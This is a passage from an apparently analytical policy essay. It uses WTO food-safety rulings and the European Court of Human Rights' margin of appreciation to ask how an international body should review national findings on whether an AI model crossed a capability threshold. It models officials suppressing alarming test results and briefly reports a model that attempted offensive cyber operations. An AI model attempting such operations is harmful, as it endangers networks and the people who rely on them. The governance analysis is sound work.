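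The panel had worked in the opposite order, summarising its own experts' answers at length before turning to the European opinions. Where the experts disagreed, it sometimes followed the majority and sometimes the view it found most specific and best supported. In the Appellate Body's view, the panel had thus decided "somewhat peremptorily" which science was best.

The European committee had concluded that oestradiol can damage DNA and that no safe level could therefore be established. The panel asked whether scientists generally accepted that the hormone damages DNA in living animals. It should instead have identified the studies the committee had used and asked whether they were respectable and whether the conclusion followed from them, but it never discussed several of them.

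The panel also failed to deal with testimony that favoured the Europeans. One expert, Vincent Cogliano, had said that the evidence proved neither side right about a safe level, and that each side was interpreting it through a different assumption. If he was right, this was the kind of disagreement between reputable scientists in which the national regulator should prevail. Another expert, Joseph Guttenplan, thought the Europeans had identified the potential harms thoroughly but had weak evidence that those harms would occur. The panel quoted both men without explaining why their answers did not help the European case. Three experts agreed that the meat posed no appreciable risk of cancer, but the Appellate Body held that neither they nor the panel had been asked to settle that point.

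### Who may advise the reviewer

The panel also erred in choosing two of the six scientists. Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis had sat on JECFA, the joint expert committee of two UN agencies whose evaluations were the basis for the Codex standards. Boisseau had helped evaluate all six hormones, and Boobis four of them. At the committee's 1999 session, Boisseau was chairman and Boobis was one of two rapporteurs. The panel asked them to judge the European assessment, which had expressly criticised JECFA's work as outdated and limited.

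The panel saw the experts' work on JECFA as an advantage because they could explain its reports better than anybody else. It added that the committee worked by consensus, so its conclusions were not theirs alone, and that scientists are used to reviewing work that contradicts their own. Canada warned that excluding such experts would leave fewer to choose from, and none in some subjects.

The Appellate Body accepted that both experts were highly qualified and that an expert may hold strong views, but it objected to their position in this dispute. It reasoned that someone who helped to write one assessment will naturally compare a rival assessment with it and defend their own. The record seemed to support this, since Boisseau had repeatedly judged the European opinions against JECFA's conclusions. The committee's consensus did not remove the problem, because members tend to identify with what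 their committee decided. The difficulty of finding experts also could not override the parties' right to a fair hearing. The Appellate Body therefore found that the panel had compromised its independence and failed to make an objective assessment.

The Appellate Body asked whether there was an objective basis for justifiable doubts about an expert's independence, and not every connection met that test. The Europeans had also objected to a statement that Boisseau made to the French Senate in 1996 and to money that Boobis received from drug companies. The Appellate Body dismissed the first complaint because the statement concerned medical uses of the hormones, and the second because nobody had shown that the companies had links to producers of these hormones or other veterinary drugs.

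This part of the ruling is awkward for any field with few experts. The people who best understand a technical method are often those who designed it or used it in an earlier assessment, and Canada's warning about the size of the expert pool was serious. A reviewer can still question such people about their own work, since the Appellate Body reasoned that the unfairness came from asking them to judge their critics' work.

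### When evidence that was sufficient becomes insufficient

For the five hormones under the provisional ban, the issue was whether the evidence could be "insufficient" when JECFA had completed evaluations. The panel reasoned that the evidence had once been sufficient, so the Europeans could treat it as insufficient only if a "critical mass" of new evidence cast doubt on the foundations of earlier knowledge.

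The Appellate Body found this too rigid. The possibility of more research, or a marginal advance in knowledge, does not make the existing evidence inadequate, but a government should not have to wait until new findings overturn the established science. It may act provisionally once new evidence from a qualified and respected source casts doubt on whether the existing studies still permit a sufficiently objective assessment. International evaluations are evidence that such an assessment is possible, but they are not conclusive and may become outdated.

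The Appellate Body also disagreed with the panel's view that a state's tolerance for risk has nothing to do with whether the evidence is sufficient. It reasoned that a state that wants a higher level of protection than the international standard provides may need to research questions that the body that set the standard never examined. The state's preferences can shape the scope and methods of its assessment, as long as they do not determine the result.

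The dispute, which began in 1996, never established whether either ban was lawful. The Appellate Body reversed the panel on oestradiol but made no finding of its own, because the panel's analysis had too many flaws and the facts were highly contested. It also left the provisional ban undecided. It had no power to return a case to the panel for new findings, so the risk assessment never received a valid review, although the dispute did produce a careful account of how to conduct one.

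### "Negligible" events and a hundred million apples, 2010

Two years later, Australia tested how far this deference extended. It had excluded New Zealand apples since the 1920s because of fire blight. In 2006 its biosecurity agency agreed to admit them under strict conditions against fire blight, European canker (another disease) and the apple leafcurling midge (a small fly). New Zealand challenged the conditions, and the WTO Appellate Body decided the appeal, *Australia – Apples*, in November 2010.

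The Australian agency had divided the path of an infection into steps and estimated the probability of each. Because data were scarce, it relied on expert judgement, translated words such as "low" or "negligible" into numerical ranges, and combined the ranges in a computer model. It gave "negligible" events, meaning those that would almost certainly not occur, a range from zero to one in a million and treated every value in that range as equally likely.

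This range has a large effect when multiplied by the volume of trade. Its average value is one in two million. If that is the chance that a single apple will pass on an infection, and a country imports 100 million apples a year (an illustrative figure), the model predicts 50 infections a year from an event that almost certainly would not happen. The panel found that the range overstated the likelihood of such events and that the agency had not properly justified it.

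Australia argued that the panel had been too intrusive, because the estimates were intermediate judgements by qualified people working with incomplete data. On Australia's reading of the 2008 test, a panel should accept such estimates if they fell within the range the scientific community could consider legitimate.

The Appellate Body rejected this reading. The lenient test of whether the science is legitimate applies to the underlying evidence. The assessor's reasoning from that evidence must be objective and coherent, in its intermediate judgements as well as its final conclusion. An agency may use expert judgement where data are missing, but it must explain how its experts reached their estimates. Otherwise the most important choices in an assessment could escape review simply because an expert had made them. The Appellate Body upheld the findings against Australia's risk assessment for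 fire blight and the midge. Australia had not appealed the finding on European canker.

The ruling preserved some deference, since Australia could still have relied on minority science about how fire blight spreads. But it let panels examine the technical detail of an assessment, where most disagreement between competent experts usually lies. Inferring how an AI model would perform on real networks from its results on a simulated one is the same sort of intermediate judgement.

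### Fish after Fukushima, 2019

The most deferential result came in a dispute about what South Korea was trying to achieve by restricting Japanese food after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. At first South Korea suspended individual products, such as cod from Aomori prefecture in 2012. In 2013 it banned all fishery products from eight prefectures and required extra tests on other food that showed traces of caesium, a radioactive element. Japan complained that these measures restricted trade more than necessary, which Article 5.6 of the SPS Agreement forbids.

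Korea had described its level of protection in three parts. It wanted radioactivity in food to stay at levels found in the ordinary environment, be as low as reasonably achievable, and give consumers a dose below one millisievert a year. Japan proposed a less restrictive alternative, which was to test the food for caesium and reject anything above a set limit. The panel calculated that this would keep consumers below one millisievert a year and ruled for Japan.

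The Appellate Body reversed that ruling in April 2019. The panel had listed all three parts of Korea's aim but had in effect tested Japan's alternative against only one, the numerical dose limit. A system that keeps people under that limit may still not keep radioactivity as low as is reasonably achievable. The panel had also found that Korea discriminated against Japanese fish, because those fish contained no more radioactivity than fish from elsewhere. The Appellate Body reversed this finding too, because the panel had considered measured contamination but neglected conditions in the region that could contaminate food later. Korea was able to keep its restrictions, although the Appellate Body did not decide that they were scientifically justified.

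A state thus gets the most deference on how safe it wants to be, and it may express that aim partly in words rather than numbers. A government could abuse this freedom by describing its aim so loosely that no alternative measure would ever satisfy it. In 2008, the Appellate Body repeated that a state may not define its level of protection so vaguely that nobody can apply the agreement's rules. The Korean precedent would transfer poorly to an AI capability threshold because the parties would agree on the threshold together, so no single government could claim the right to define it.

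### Doctrine and practice

The SPS test is deferential on paper, but states defending health measures have lost most of the cases. *The Changing Faces of Deference under the WTO SPS and TBT Agreements*, a 2025 article in the *Journal of World Trade*, finds that panels tend to scrutinise risk assessments closely, sometimes in a way that resembles de novo review, and invariably find a violation. Panels have applied the same standard under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), which covers most other product rules, with very different results. In the most recent TBT disputes, Australia successfully defended its plain packaging for cigarettes, and the EU won on essential issues in a dispute over biofuels.

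The contrast suggests that the formula does not determine how deferential a panel will be. Differences in the obligations may partly explain this. The SPS Agreement requires a risk assessment, which gives a panel a long technical document to examine for flaws. A government defending a TBT measure has no such general duty. According to Weiler and colleagues' text from the WTO secretariat, the government may also depart from international standards for reasons other than science, such as technological problems or geography.

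The way panels learn about science is another part of the explanation. They ask experts to explain the assessment, and an expert who finds a study unconvincing will usually say so. The panel can then easily come to prefer the expert's view. The 2008 ruling forbids this, but in a technical argument it is hard to separate "this conclusion lacks support" from "I would have concluded something else". The Australian case shows how a panel can respect that distinction and still examine almost everything.

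However, a long list of defeats for national measures is weaker evidence of excessive scrutiny than it looks. Litigation is slow and expensive, so exporting countries mostly challenge the measures they expect to beat. Japan's apple rules were probably among the easier targets. The win rate leaves out the many measures that states did not challenge, and one would need to compare those with the challenged measures to judge whether the scrutiny was excessive.

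Jacqueline Peel, an Australian scholar of international law, makes a more basic criticism in *Of Apples and Oranges (and Hormones in Beef)* (2012). She argues that the case law lacks a clear rationale for the amount of deference it gives. The Appellate Body has set limits on panels' review but has said much less about the reasons for them. If panels defer because of regulators' expertise, they should defer more to a strong agency than to a weak one, but if they defer out of respect for democratic choice, they should defer on values and much less on facts. Without a stated reason, later panels can describe the same test and apply it with very different strictness, as the trade law record suggests they have. The negotiators of an AI agreement could avoid this by stating the reason for deference along with the standard.

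The case for close review rests on the danger that the secretariat described in 1998. A government that wants to protect its apple growers without saying so will commission a risk assessment, and the bias will appear in places such as the probability range chosen for a negligible event. A panel that checked only the scientists' credentials and the procedure would miss it. Guzman's reply, that a protectionist government can simply claim to tolerate almost no risk, has some force after the Korean case. But a state that does this has to apply the same strictness consistently, and it cannot claim that the science compelled the restriction, because other governments can see that it made a political choice.

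### After the Appellate Body

The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019, when two members' terms ended and left only one of its seven seats filled. Three members must hear each appeal. The United States had blocked appointments for years, complaining that the body was exceeding its powers.

Panels still issue reports, and the earlier rulings still guide them. But WTO members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, and appeals now stay pending indefinitely because the Appellate Body has no one to hear them. A government that dislikes a finding about its science can therefore block the report by appealing. Some members, including the EU, China, Canada, Australia and Japan, have agreed to use arbitration in place of appeals among themselves, but the United States has not.

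Two SPS disputes since 2022 show how the arbitration arrangement can affect whether a panel's findings become binding. Costa Rica had restricted fresh avocados from Mexico to keep out a disease called sunblotch. In April 2022 a panel found that Costa Rica's risk assessments did not meet the SPS Agreement's requirements. Both countries had joined the arrangement, neither appealed, and WTO members adopted the report the following month. In December 2024 Costa Rica won a case against Panama, when a panel found that several Panamanian restrictions on Costa Rican food broke the SPS Agreement. Panama had not joined the arrangement and appealed to the vacant Appellate Body, so the panel's findings are not binding while the appeal is pending.

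## How does the European Court of Human Rights apply the margin of appreciation?

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints, mostly from individuals but also from other states, that a country has broken the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 countries. The court's margin of appreciation is probably the best-known form of deference in international law. The doctrine began with something close to a capability finding, a government's official conclusion that a danger had passed a defined level.

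### Emergencies that states declare for themselves

Article 15 of the convention lets a state suspend some of its obligations in a "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. The state itself declares the emergency, and may then be able to do things the convention normally forbids, such as detaining suspects without trial.

Smith's *The Margin of Appreciation and Human Rights Protection* traces the doctrine to a 1950s case in which Greece complained about Britain's emergency measures in Cyprus. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the court did, gave Britain some discretion over which measures the emergency strictly required. In *Lawless v. Ireland*, the Commission and the court extended that discretion to whether an emergency existed at all. Smith calls the result a double margin, because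 the state has discretion in judging both the danger and the response.

The Commission defined the threshold for an emergency in a 1969 case against the military government of Greece. It held that an emergency must be actual or imminent, affect the whole nation, threaten the organised life of the community, and be too serious for ordinary measures. It found that Greece had not faced such an emergency. According to Smith, this was the only time up to 2009 that the Strasbourg institutions rejected a state's claim that an emergency existed.

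The standard statement of the margin of appreciation in emergencies comes from *The Republic of Ireland v The United Kingdom* (1978), which concerned detention without trial in Northern Ireland. The court held that national authorities, through their "direct and continuous contact with the pressing needs of the moment", are in principle better placed than an international judge to decide whether an emergency exists and how to respond. By sixteen votes to one, it found no proof that Britain had gone further than the situation required. The case is a weaker precedent than it looks on whether an emergency exists, because Ireland did not dispute that there was one.

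The parties in *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) disputed how the European Court of Human Rights should apply the margin of appreciation. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain declared an emergency and detained foreign terrorism suspects whom it could not deport because they might face torture. Eleven of them complained to the Court. The government replied that British judges had tested its assessment of the threat. A special tribunal had examined the evidence, some of it secret, and heard witnesses under cross-examination. The tribunal, the Court of Appeal and eight of nine Law Lords had accepted that there was an emergency.

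The Strasbourg court accepted it too, but held that most of the detentions were unlawful because the scheme covered only foreigners, although British citizens also posed a threat. ECHR Blog's *Two Grand Chamber Judgments Today* (2009) noted that the compensation was much lower than usual, partly, the court explained, because Britain had acted in good faith.

The court thus deferred on the danger, particularly since national judges had examined it, and reviewed the response more closely. This division would work badly for a conditional halt, because the agreement would already have fixed the response and the finding would be the main thing left to review. A body that copied the court would defer on the question that decides whether the developer must stop.

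Smith also reports criticism of how little the court has investigated emergencies. In *Brannigan and McBride* (1993), another case about Northern Ireland, the court relied on the material before it and on the facts of two earlier judgments, one 15 years old and one 32. The legal scholars Oren Gross and Fionnuala Ní Aoláin think review should be strictest when a state departs from its normal obligations. The court has since become somewhat stricter. According to the Council of Europe's *National Security and European Case-Law*, it now tends to require national bodies to verify that an alleged threat has a reasonable basis in fact.

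### What widens and narrows the margin

The court gave the doctrine its general form in *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976). An English court had convicted a British publisher of obscenity for issuing *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a guide for schoolchildren with a frank section on sex. The Strasbourg judges found no uniform European conception of morals and held that national authorities were better placed to judge what the protection of morals required. They upheld the conviction, but added that the margin "goes hand in hand with a European supervision".

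The court now applies the margin to almost every right in the convention. The width of the margin depends on several factors, and in the same case some can support a wide margin and others a narrow one.

| Factor | Tends to widen the margin | Tends to narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| The right at stake | The state must balance competing rights | The case affects an important part of a person's identity or existence |
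| The people affected | The rule applies to the public in general | The rule singles out a group with a history of discrimination |
| European consensus | States disagree, especially on moral questions | Most states have adopted the same approach |
| The subject | Economic policy, social policy or the environment | Political debate on matters of public interest |
| The national process | Parliament and the courts weighed the competing interests | There is no sign that anyone weighed them |

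A state can lose even when the court grants it a wide margin. McGoldrick points to many cases in which the court held that a state had overstepped such a margin.

Consensus is the most disputed factor. Critics ask which states count, how many must agree, and whether the court should look at their laws or at social attitudes. Whether the court finds a consensus may also depend on how it frames the question. In a case about a Turkish university's ban on headscarves, the court asked whether European states shared a view of religion's place in society, and they did not. McGoldrick notes that it would have found near-unanimity if it had asked whether adult women could wear religious clothing at university.

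A reviewer of AI findings could look for a consensus among institutes. If four institutes had independently tested a model and found that it had crossed the threshold, a fifth that disagreed would need to explain why. Their agreement would be evidence about the model, whereas agreement in a case about morals is mainly evidence about opinion. The framing problem would remain, because institutes could agree about what the model did in a test but disagree about whether it did so "unaided".

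In *S and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the court ruled against Britain's practice of keeping DNA samples and fingerprints from people who had not been convicted. It held that a state claiming a "pioneer role" in new technology bears a special responsibility for striking the right balance. On this reasoning, the home states of the most advanced AI developers would receive closer scrutiny because of their lead.

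### Protocol 15

For decades the doctrine existed only in the court's case law. Governments, notably Britain's, wanted it in the convention itself and agreed to this at a conference in Brighton in 2012. The resulting Protocol 15, in force since August 2021, adds a paragraph to the preamble affirming that the states have the primary responsibility for securing convention rights, in accordance with the principle of subsidiarity, and that they enjoy a margin of appreciation subject to the court's supervision. Subsidiarity means that a higher authority should act only where a lower one falls short.

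Nicolas Bratza, then the court's president, had told government representatives that the judges saw no useful purpose in putting a doctrine that needs flexibility into the treaty (quoted in Spielmann 2012, *Allowing the Right Margin*). The protocol does not set the width of the margin, so the court still decides that case by case. A similar preamble to an AI agreement would give a reviewing body much less direction than WTO panels get from Article 17.6 of the Anti-Dumping Agreement, which sets separate tests for facts and law.

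### Noise, hostages, advertising and the climate

*Hatton v. the United Kingdom* (2003) is the closest the court has come to reviewing disputed measurements. People living near Heathrow complained that night flights disturbed their sleep. A scheme introduced in 1993 gave each type of aircraft a noise score and capped the airport's total between 11.30 p.m. and 6 a.m. A later review suggested that noise might have fallen during those hours but had probably increased over the full night, from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., because more aircraft were flying after 6 a.m.

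The residents and the government disagreed about whether the scheme had made night noise worse. The court said it could not make "any firm findings" but still ruled for the government. It held that authorities must carry out appropriate studies before such decisions, but do not need comprehensive data on every aspect of the problem. Two years earlier, a smaller panel of the court had ruled for the residents, largely because it thought the government had done too little research on sleep.

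In Model M's case, a reviewer following *Hatton* would check that the home institute had run suitable tests and considered objections. It could then uphold the finding without deciding whether the four-hour limit had hidden the model's ability. In *Hatton*, the court could leave the measurements unresolved because it was judging a compromise between sleep and the economy. A capability threshold involves no such compromise, so a reviewer that didn't settle the disputed measurement would leave most of the case undecided.

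The court has also allowed a margin for expert decisions in a crisis. In *Finogenov v. Russia* (2011), it examined Russia's use of a narcotic gas to end a mass hostage-taking at a Moscow theatre in 2002. The gas killed many of the hostages. The court gave the authorities a margin at least on "the military and technical aspects", even where their decisions looked doubtful in hindsight. But it held Russia responsible for poor planning of the evacuation and medical care. A national institute that has weeks to test a model has a weaker claim to this latitude than a commander in a siege.

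The quality of the national debate was decisive in *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013). Britain's ban on paid political advertising on television and radio had prevented an animal-rights group from broadcasting its advertisement. Nine of the seventeen judges upheld the ban, giving considerable weight to how rigorously Parliament and the British courts had reviewed the rules and the reasons for them. In *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary* (2010), the court ruled against Hungary, finding no evidence that legislators had weighed the competing interests before barring everyone under partial guardianship from voting.

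McGoldrick takes "quality" to mean a substantive and credible discussion of the rights at stake, with no particular standard of debate. An AI agreement could similarly reward an institute for, for example, publishing its reasons for a test's time limit and answering a foreign institute's contrary results. This would encourage good practice, and outsiders could check whether it was followed. But the argument is stronger for laws than for measurements. Parliament has the authority to choose between free speech and fair elections, so a careful debate adds to the legitimacy of its choice. A careful debate about Model M makes the institute's finding more likely to be right, but doesn't make up for an error in it.

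The most promising model for AI may be *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), in which an association of older women complained about weak climate policy. Switzerland had missed its target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below the 1990 level by 2020. The court gave states little latitude over whether to combat climate change and set adequate targets, citing the gravity of the threat and states' general agreement on the goal. It left them a wide margin over how to meet those targets. The court relied heavily on the UN's climate panel for the science. Sixteen of the seventeen judges found a violation.

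An AI agreement could borrow the distinction between ends and means. States would have no latitude over the threshold, but each could decide how to enforce a halt under its own law. Testing methods are harder to classify because they look like means but can affect whether a model appears to cross the threshold. An institute can change that result by choosing four-hour runs over eight-hour runs, whereas a country that chooses wind power over nuclear power doesn't change its emissions target. A state would surely claim that its testing methods were means, but a wide margin over them could undo the narrow margin over the threshold.

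### Bosphorus and the trusted system

The court sometimes defers to a whole system of rights protection. Bosphorus Airways, a Turkish charter company, leased an aircraft from Yugoslavia's national airline. In 1993 Ireland impounded the aircraft in Dublin under a European Community regulation that implemented UN sanctions, and the Community's court upheld the seizure. The company then complained to the European Court of Human Rights.

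The Strasbourg court ruled for Ireland in 2005. It first found that Community law protected fundamental rights in a way "equivalent" to the convention, meaning comparable but not necessarily identical. The court then presumed that Ireland had respected the convention, because it had only carried out a legal obligation that left it no discretion. A complainant can rebut this presumption by showing that protection in the particular case was "manifestly deficient", but the company could not show this.

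The presumption does not always apply, and it can be rebutted. In *Michaud v. France* (2012), the court refused to apply it because a French court had not referred the question to the EU's court, so the EU's review system had never fully examined the complaint. The first successful rebuttal came in 2021, when the court found that France had sent a man to prison in Romania despite solid evidence of the conditions he would face there.

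A reviewing body could save work in the same way. It would approve an institute after examining its methods, staff and independence, and then presume that its findings were sound. Belfield's proposal to certify national regimes would provide a basis for this. The body would reject a finding if, for instance, the logs showed that a software fault had ended most of the runs. It would probably accept the finding on Model M, because a four-hour limit with a plausible reason is not a manifest deficiency. The body would therefore catch blunders but miss many debatable choices about elicitation.

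Six of the seventeen judges in *Bosphorus* agreed with the outcome but worried that the test set a low standard and could create unequal obligations among states. The analogy is also imperfect because Ireland was relying on a system with a court outside its control, whereas an institute that clears its own country's model may have no independent body overseeing it.

### Does the margin help states win?

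The governments that asked for Protocol 15 expected to win more cases if the Court invoked the margin more often. Some judges also linked the margin to outcomes. In a 2011 dissent that Spielmann quotes, Giorgio Malinverni wrote that a narrow margin generally leads to a violation and a wide one usually leads to an acquittal.

In *Subsidiarity does not win cases* (2023), Molbæk-Steensig tested the assumption by comparing the outcomes of judgments that mentioned the margin with those of judgments that did not, using data on 21,954 judgments from 1960 to 2019. She also coded 202 important cases decided between 2012 and the end of 2019, recording who had mentioned the margin and for what purpose.

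The phrase "margin of appreciation" was most common, relative to the number of cases, in the 1980s and 1990s, long before the Brighton conference. In the coded cases, the court used it more often than governments did. About two-thirds of the mentions did not specify how wide the margin was, and only about 3% described it as narrow. In 17% of the cases, the phrase had no effect on the court's reasoning, either because only a party or a dissenting judge had raised it or because the court had recited it without using it.

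The court found a violation in 56% of its decisions in judgments that mentioned the margin, and in 80% of those in other judgments (one judgment can contain several decisions). In a simple regression, the share of decisions that the state won was 23 percentage points higher when the judgment mentioned the margin. But Molbæk-Steensig concludes that there is no clear relationship, because the regression explained only about 4% of the variation in outcomes.

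She thinks the phrase is a sign of a hard case. The court usually rejects hopeless complaints before judgment and condemns obvious violations quickly, so states have better odds in difficult cases, where judges are also more likely to discuss the margin. Her figures partly support this. The gap falls to 21 points after allowing for whether the court's largest formation heard the case, to 17 after allowing for separate opinions by individual judges, and to 12 after allowing for the importance the court assigned to the case.

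A gap of 12 points is still substantial, and the low explanatory power is weak evidence against it. Only about one judgment in twelve mentioned the margin, so the phrase could explain only a little of the variation across all judgments even if it mattered a lot where it appeared. She also reports that the margin seems to reduce the state's chances under some articles, including Article 8, on private life. But her estimates show only a smaller advantage there. For Article 8, the general gain of 22 points falls by about 6, to roughly 16.

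States do better in cases that mention the margin, but this doesn't prove that the doctrine causes them to win, since judges may mention it after deciding for the state on other grounds. Molbæk-Steensig repeated her finding in her thesis, *The margin of appreciation at the European Court of Human Rights* (2024). She also points out that more than 90% of applications never reach a judgment, and that the court may be deferring to states when it rejects them. Under an AI agreement, counting published rulings would likewise measure deference poorly if the reviewing body could quietly decline to examine a national finding.

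### How the court handles scientific evidence

Critics of the court's environmental judgments object that it defers to national authorities on science without properly examining the evidence. They divide national conclusions into three kinds: whether the authorities could foresee a serious risk, whether they shared the burden fairly, and which measures they should take. The court tends to allow a wide margin on all three, although foreseeing a risk seldom depends on local circumstances. For example, air pollution that harms children's lungs in Poland will also harm them in Luxembourg. The critics want the court to check such conclusions against independent sources such as the World Health Organization, which it already consults when national authorities have produced no findings.

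The court can also appoint experts, but has used its investigative powers more often to visit places and hear witnesses. In his dissent in the Swiss climate case, Judge Tim Eicke wrote that detailed engagement with scientific evidence is "not currently part of the Court's working practices".

When the court ruled against the state in *Pavlov v. Russia* (2022), it made its own assessment of industrial pollution because the Russian courts had not asked whether the government's measures worked. It relied largely on the state's own environmental reports. Judge Lobov complained in dissent that the majority had turned a duty to make an effort into a duty to achieve a result. In several such judgments, the court has inferred from years of continued pollution that a government was careless. A reviewer of AI findings could not safely rely on this kind of inference, because the corresponding evidence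 would be an attack by a model that a national institute had cleared.

### Hidden reasons and double standards

The doctrine has drawn strong criticism, including from judges. Judge Jan De Meyer dismissed references to the margin as "unnecessary circumlocutions". McGoldrick describes a related complaint that the court often decides for itself whether a measure is proportionate, and then adds that the state stayed within its margin or exceeded it. The losing side learns little about which reason was decisive. In an influential 1999 article, the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti argued that the doctrine conflicts with the universality of human rights, and that varying margins in similar cases raise suspicions of double standards.

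Defenders reply that critics expect the wrong kind of uniformity. According to McGoldrick, the convention sets minimum standards, and states have the first responsibility for meeting them. Above that minimum, states may protect rights more generously or strike different balances, so the convention is designed to allow some variation.

This is a good answer to the complaint about variation in matters of morals or social policy, but it doesn't address the complaint about hidden reasons, which resembles Peel's criticism of the WTO rulings. A state would want to know why a rival's model had passed under a wider margin than its own model was given.

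### Latitude over values and latitude over facts

The court applies the margin of appreciation to judgements of both value and fact. In *Handyside*, it let the United Kingdom decide how strictly to protect children's morals, which was a choice about values. In the emergency cases, it also accepted a government's view of how dangerous the situation was, which was largely a judgement of fact.

In a 2009 opinion that Spielmann quotes, Judge Christos Rozakis argued that the court should allow a margin only where national authorities are "really better placed" to assess local and specific conditions. In his view, a lack of agreement among European states was not enough by itself to justify one.

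A claim about what a model can do would rarely pass this test. A model with the same tools has the same abilities in Helsinki as in Washington, and national traditions don't affect whether it can break into a network. The home institute may have better access and more practice, which affect the quality of its evidence but don't entitle it to a different answer.

Values can still enter a finding through the choice of how much certainty to require. Model M succeeded in eight of twenty runs, against a threshold of half. A model whose true success rate was exactly half would, by chance, succeed in eight or fewer runs in about a quarter of all twenty-run tests. Two institutes that agreed on all these facts could still report different findings. One might accept the uncertainty and report "not crossed", while another, more worried about missing a dangerous model, might report that it could not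 rule out a crossing. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence a scientist should require depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong.

This leaves a state a little room to claim latitude over values. The negotiators could remove that room by writing the required level of confidence into the agreement, along with the threshold. If they did not, the home state would choose how much risk of a mistaken clearance people in other countries must bear.

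## Does a finding of "not crossed" deserve less deference than a finding of "crossed"?

In the WTO's food disputes, the exporting country suspected that the importing government's claim of danger served that government's own producers. Hoekman and Trachtman (2010), in *Continued suspense*, suggest reading the SPS Agreement's demand for scientific evidence as "an objective indicator of protectionist intent", since a government with no science behind its rule probably has another motive.

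By contrast, when a home state finds that its own developer's AI model is below the threshold, the developer carries on working, and other states share the damage if the finding is wrong. The trade tribunals' reason for suspicion therefore applies to findings of "not crossed".

A finding of "crossed" usually goes against the home state's interests, and people tend to believe a witness who admits a damaging fact. This is the basic argument for asymmetric deference, under which the reviewing body would accept most home-state findings of "crossed" and closely examine findings of "not crossed".

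### Who gains from a mistake

| Mistake | Home state | Rival state |
|---|---|---|
| "Not crossed", although the model has crossed | Its developer keeps its income and its lead, and the state bears part of any harm | It bears part of any harm, and its own developer falls further behind |
| "Crossed", although the model has not | Its developer loses income and perhaps its lead | Its own developer gains time to catch up, though local users may lose a useful model |

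Finke puts the best American models about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cites experts who think the gap is three to six months. A needless six-month halt could remove most of that lead if Chinese developers kept working below the threshold. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the prevailing belief behind White House policy is that the United States must dominate AI and outpace China.

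The American institute has conflicting official duties. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave it the job of testing models for dangerous capabilities and of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. A developer would probably describe an international halt in those terms.

### A worked example

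A hypothetical example shows how much this should matter. Suppose the institute tests 1,000 models, 300 of which have crossed the threshold. Before testing, the chance that a given model has crossed is therefore 30%. The institute reports "crossed" for 80% of the models that have crossed and, wrongly, for 10% of the others.

Now suppose that officials suppress half of all "crossed" reports, chosen at random, and announce "not crossed" instead.

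| Announcement | Models that have crossed | Models that have not | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Crossed", honest reporting | 240 | 70 | 77.4% |
| "Not crossed", honest reporting | 60 | 630 | 8.7% |
| "Crossed", half suppressed | 120 | 35 | 77.4% |
| "Not crossed", half suppressed | 180 | 665 | 21.3% |

Suppression removes correct and mistaken findings of "crossed" in the same proportion, so a remaining "crossed" finding is as likely to be correct as before. But it adds 155 models to those found "not crossed", 120 of which have actually crossed. This more than doubles the chance that a model found "not crossed" is over the threshold.

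Whether the reviewing body should act differently depends on the costs of the two mistakes. Let *c* be the cost of a needless halt, *m* the cost of missing a real crossing, and *p* the chance that the model has crossed. A halt is needless with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*c*. Letting the developer continue has an expected cost of *pm*. The halt is the cheaper choice when *pm* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to:

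*p* > *c* / (*c* + *m*)

| Cost of a missed crossing | Halt if the chance exceeds | After an honest "not crossed" (8.7%) | After "not crossed" with suppression (21.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times *c* | 25% | Continue | Continue |
| 5 times *c* | 16.7% | Continue | Halt |
| 20 times *c* | 4.8% | Halt | Halt |

With these test results, suppression changes the decision only if a missed crossing is between about 3.7 and 10.5 times as bad as a needless halt. Below that range, the reviewing body can tolerate some dishonesty. Above it, even an honest clearance is too weak to rely on, and the body should ask for better tests whether or not it trusts the institute. In the middle case, officials would need to suppress only about 30% of the reports, rather than half, to change the decision.

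In that case, the 30% chance before any test is also above the cut-off, so a reviewer with no finding would order the halt. A developer whose model is below the threshold therefore needs a clearance that other states can believe. Suppression protects developers whose models have crossed the threshold and harms those whose models have not.

This result depends heavily on the share of models assumed to have crossed. If only 10% had crossed, the same suppression would raise the chance that a model had crossed despite a "not crossed" finding from 2.4% to 6.6%. If a missed crossing were five times as bad as a needless halt, the reviewer would let the developer continue in either case.

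### How likely is suppression?

The American record shows officials controlling what the institute publishes, but it does not show them hiding alarming results. In June 2026, officials told the institute to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Senator Budd asked the White House in a letter to let the institute publish its research (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In November, the institute still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) added that its staff were reporting informally to a White House office.

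The American and British institutes did publish one assessment after the June order. Their joint findings, released in July, covered Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations in their tests. A government that published its findings on foreign models and withheld those on its own would deserve suspicion, but a single report doesn't establish that pattern. Khanna also complains that the American institute stopped publishing its results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, so the restrictions did not protect only American companies.

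If an institute withholds every result instead of replacing the unwelcome ones, the reviewer stays at the starting figure of 30%. If it publishes only its "not crossed" findings, the reviewer can infer from its silence that the threshold was crossed. But other states can make that inference only if they know that a test took place. Under the American framework, neither the government nor the companies have to release results or even disclose that a company took part, according to CBS News.

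The home state would also suffer from a missed crossing, which limits its incentive to lie. Suppose a missed crossing does the world five times as much harm as a needless halt, and the home state bears all the harm from the halt but only a fifth of the harm from the missed crossing. It would then want a halt if the probability of a crossing were above 50%, against 16.7% for the world. At a probability of 77.4%, it would still want the halt. By this reckoning, it would gain from suppressing a "crossed" report only if its share of the harm from a missed crossing were below about 6%.

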